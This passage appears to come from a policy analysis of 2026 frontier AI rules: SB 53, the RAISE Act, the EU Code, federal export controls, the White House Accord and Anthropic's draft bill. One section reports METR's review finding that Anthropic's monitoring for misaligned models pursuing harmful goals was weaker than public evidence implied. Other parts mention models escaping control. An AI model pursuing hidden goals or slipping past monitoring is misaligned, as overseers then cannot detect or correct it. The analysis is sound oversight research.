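SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own and no default for doubtful cases. Suppose one company promises stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, and another promises only to use its judgement. If neither can rule out a danger in its model and both release with ordinary safeguards, only the first has broken California law. This makes careful promises riskier, so the law may encourage companies to write vaguer ones.

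An external standard would apply the same test to both models. The EU Code comes closer to this, because a regulator can interpret its terms "acceptable" and "state-of-the-art" against the developer.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at will, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, after the law took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it. It is unclear whether California would enforce the RSP, because Anthropic says it meets the new laws through public documentation that includes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. A promise that appears only in the RSP may therefore have no legal force.

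Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company that saved $50 million by dropping safeguards would need to commit 50 violations before the maximum penalties matched its savings. The law does not let the state stop a release.

SB 53 is more useful against secrecy. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This matters for automated research because the models used for it may never be sold.

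The lapse on Anthropic's contractor platforms shows a limit of this protection. The classifiers stayed off there until April 2026, more than three months after SB 53 took effect. But under the law, giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Whether the lapse was a violation would depend on what the company promised about such uses in its framework.

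New York's RAISE Act will add a similar duty on 1 January 2027. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, an external standard that no company could have edited. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

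The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains no such ban. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amendments also removed third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

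New York still goes further than California in some ways. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, although it covers ownership and contacts and is not a safety test. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and may require companies to report more, which could include how they handle inconclusive tests.

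Neither state law is secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### What the laws make of a rival's model

Developers often argue that their models add little risk because competitors already offer the same help. California's law leaves little room for this argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Information being available from a competitor's chatbot does not qualify it for this exclusion.

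The EU Code exempts a model from all its security measures if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But it also allows a single company to end the duty for weaker models by publishing a stronger one for download.

### Federal action in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes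 that this amounts to licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and neither state law could have brought it about. A developer cannot rewrite the government's threshold, and officials can choose to act when the danger is uncertain. But nobody outside the government knows what the threshold is. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without a published standard, a developer cannot prepare safeguards in advance, and the public cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence of danger or for some other reason. Officials could also ignore a dangerous model without breaking any rule.

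Amodei wanted the order to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

The White House instead chose a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI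 safety.

The Accord now has deadlines. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An audit against weak standards could make careful and careless companies look alike, as King and Lenox feared the chemical industry's code would.

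News reports of the Accord mention no rule for doubtful cases and no penalty for breaking the agreement. The Accord could still become the basis for law, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering binding regulation.

### What an outside reviewer can do

Companies can arrange an outside review without waiting for a legislature, and it can be more thorough than one by an understaffed regulator. In METR's October 2026 review, for example, Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals of their own. They worked from Anthropic's report, including examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

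The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

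Agreement on these grounds does not last, since a model that is safe because it is not very capable may have a more capable successor with the same safeguards. Three weeks after the review, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The review's findings also had no automatic consequences. Under a rule that counts doubt against the developer, a failure to rule out misalignment would trigger safeguards or a delay. Jurkovic and colleagues could publish their opinion, but they could not order more tests, make Anthropic release the withheld examples or stop it from using a model. METR had better access for its November work on the pace of research, but no more authority.

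Reviewers also depend on the company for access, and it can stop inviting a harsh one. The EU Code offers some protection. A signatory must give independent evaluators free access to its most capable models, may not retaliate against them, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees but not outside reviewers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) argued that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom and that companies must slow down. As part of the essay's plan, Anthropic committed to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They could notice a lapse like the one on the contractor platforms far sooner than someone reading a report. But unless a government acts on what they find, they lack the backing that inspectors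 in the American nuclear industry had from a regulator that could shut a plant down.

### Agreements between competitors

In the earlier game, both companies kept their safeguards if each trusted the other enough. A direct agreement could provide that trust without a new law, and one briefly looked possible in September. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown.

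Chatbot subscribers sued on 18 September, claiming that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

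The legal risk depends on what companies agree to. Competition law targets agreements that restrict what customers can buy, and a joint promise to release models more slowly looks much more like such an agreement than a shared testing method does. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of any agreement. But the suit can discourage useful talks even if it fails, because lawyers tend to advise silence while a case is open. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption and favoured guidance from regulators. Guidance could make clear that companies may exchange test methods and jailbreak warnings, and leave the harder question of a joint slowdown to the government.

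Karpf raises a different objection, that the AI industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares. If the leading companies designed a slowdown, it could protect their lead as well as the public. If a legislature set the pace, companies would follow the law without needing an agreement among themselves, and their rivals and customers would have a say in the terms.

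### Anthropic's proposals for legislation

In June, Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for federal law that would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. The government could block risky models, and federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict.

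A draft bill followed in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, drawing on a copy that Politico obtained, describes how it would work:

- Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided that this did not affect their independence.
- An evaluator who found a risk of catastrophe would have to tell the department within 72 hours.
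- The department would have to take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.
- No other federal agency could suspend the model.

The harm would have to reach $1 billion or include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. California's law uses almost the same limit, and any limit has a case just below it, so TechSpot is unfair to mock this one for allowing 49 deaths.

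The burden of proof is a more serious problem. Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold, but under its draft bill the government would have to show a judge that a model could cause a catastrophe. Being unable to rule out the danger might not be enough, depending on how much evidence the judge required. The draft would also have prevented an action like the Commerce Department's on 12 June, which needed no judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that change, although a hearing would also protect the public from arbitrary decisions.

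The 72-hour rule would correct the main weakness of voluntary review, because evaluators' findings would go directly to someone who could act on them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then set out five principles for a law: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. On the speed limits, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days.

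Unlike the other rules, a fixed wait applies whether or not anyone can show that a threshold has been crossed, so nobody needs to settle whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 2.1. But it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, and it achieves little if nobody uses the time to test.

The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much precaution Anthropic thinks it can take alone. But the company also said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. If it does while competitors continue, it will have taken a costly precaution after weakening its policy. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected heavy losses.

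### Objections to mandatory precaution

The most common objection is cost, and its strength depends on what the rule requires. In the earlier hypothetical example, safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion in expected harm if the model were dangerous, so they were worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 1%. If the company must also delay release by ten weeks, at $100 million a week, the total cost rises to $1.05 billion and the break-even probability to 21%.

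False alarms then matter much more. Suppose that tests cannot clear ten models, one of which is dangerous. Safeguards on all ten cost $500 million and prevent $5 billion in harm. Adding a ten-week delay for each model raises the total cost to $10.5 billion without preventing more harm. These figures overstate the cost to society because they include developers' lost sales, even though customers could use another model in the meantime. If the harm were closer to Righetti's estimate of $100 billion a year, even the delays would be worth their cost.

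A law could therefore require screening and protection of the weights on doubt alone, but require evidence before a government could block a release. Anthropic's draft bill is easier to defend on blocking releases. As TechSpot describes it, however, the draft has no default requiring safeguards when tests are inconclusive.

Critics also doubt that regulators know enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would require a government body, CAISI, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster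 and more independently than a new market of private assessors.

Regulators' limited expertise is also a reason to put the burden of proof on developers. To prove a model dangerous, a regulator needs its own laboratory trials and months of access. If the developer must show that the model is safe, the regulator can start from the developer's evidence and look for gaps, as METR did in October. This still takes skilled people, but fewer of them, and a staff shortage then delays the company rather than letting the model through by default.

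A last objection is that a law will apply to companies it was not meant for. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had 5 to 15 companies in mind, and warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Precaution is hard to justify for a model far behind the frontier, so they urged the Commission to update the threshold.

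### The rules compared

The last two rows are proposals.

| Rule | Does doubt count against the developer? | Can the developer rewrite the threshold? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the Code of Practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, for signatories, through the safety margin | Yes, but it must justify the change to the AI Office | Corrective orders, removal from the market, fines of up to 3% of turnover |
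| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, if it publishes its reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Federal early access and export controls, June 2026 | At officials' discretion | No, but the threshold is not public | Possible forced withdrawal, as on 12 June |
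| White House Accord, September 2026 | No known rule | Unclear until the minimum standards appear | No known legal penalty |
| METR's October 2026 review | Reviewers can report doubt but cannot act on it | Yes | Bad publicity |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No, the government must persuade a judge | No | A court can stop the release |
| Amodei's waiting period | The wait applies without any test | Only while it is voluntary | Bad publicity while it is voluntary |
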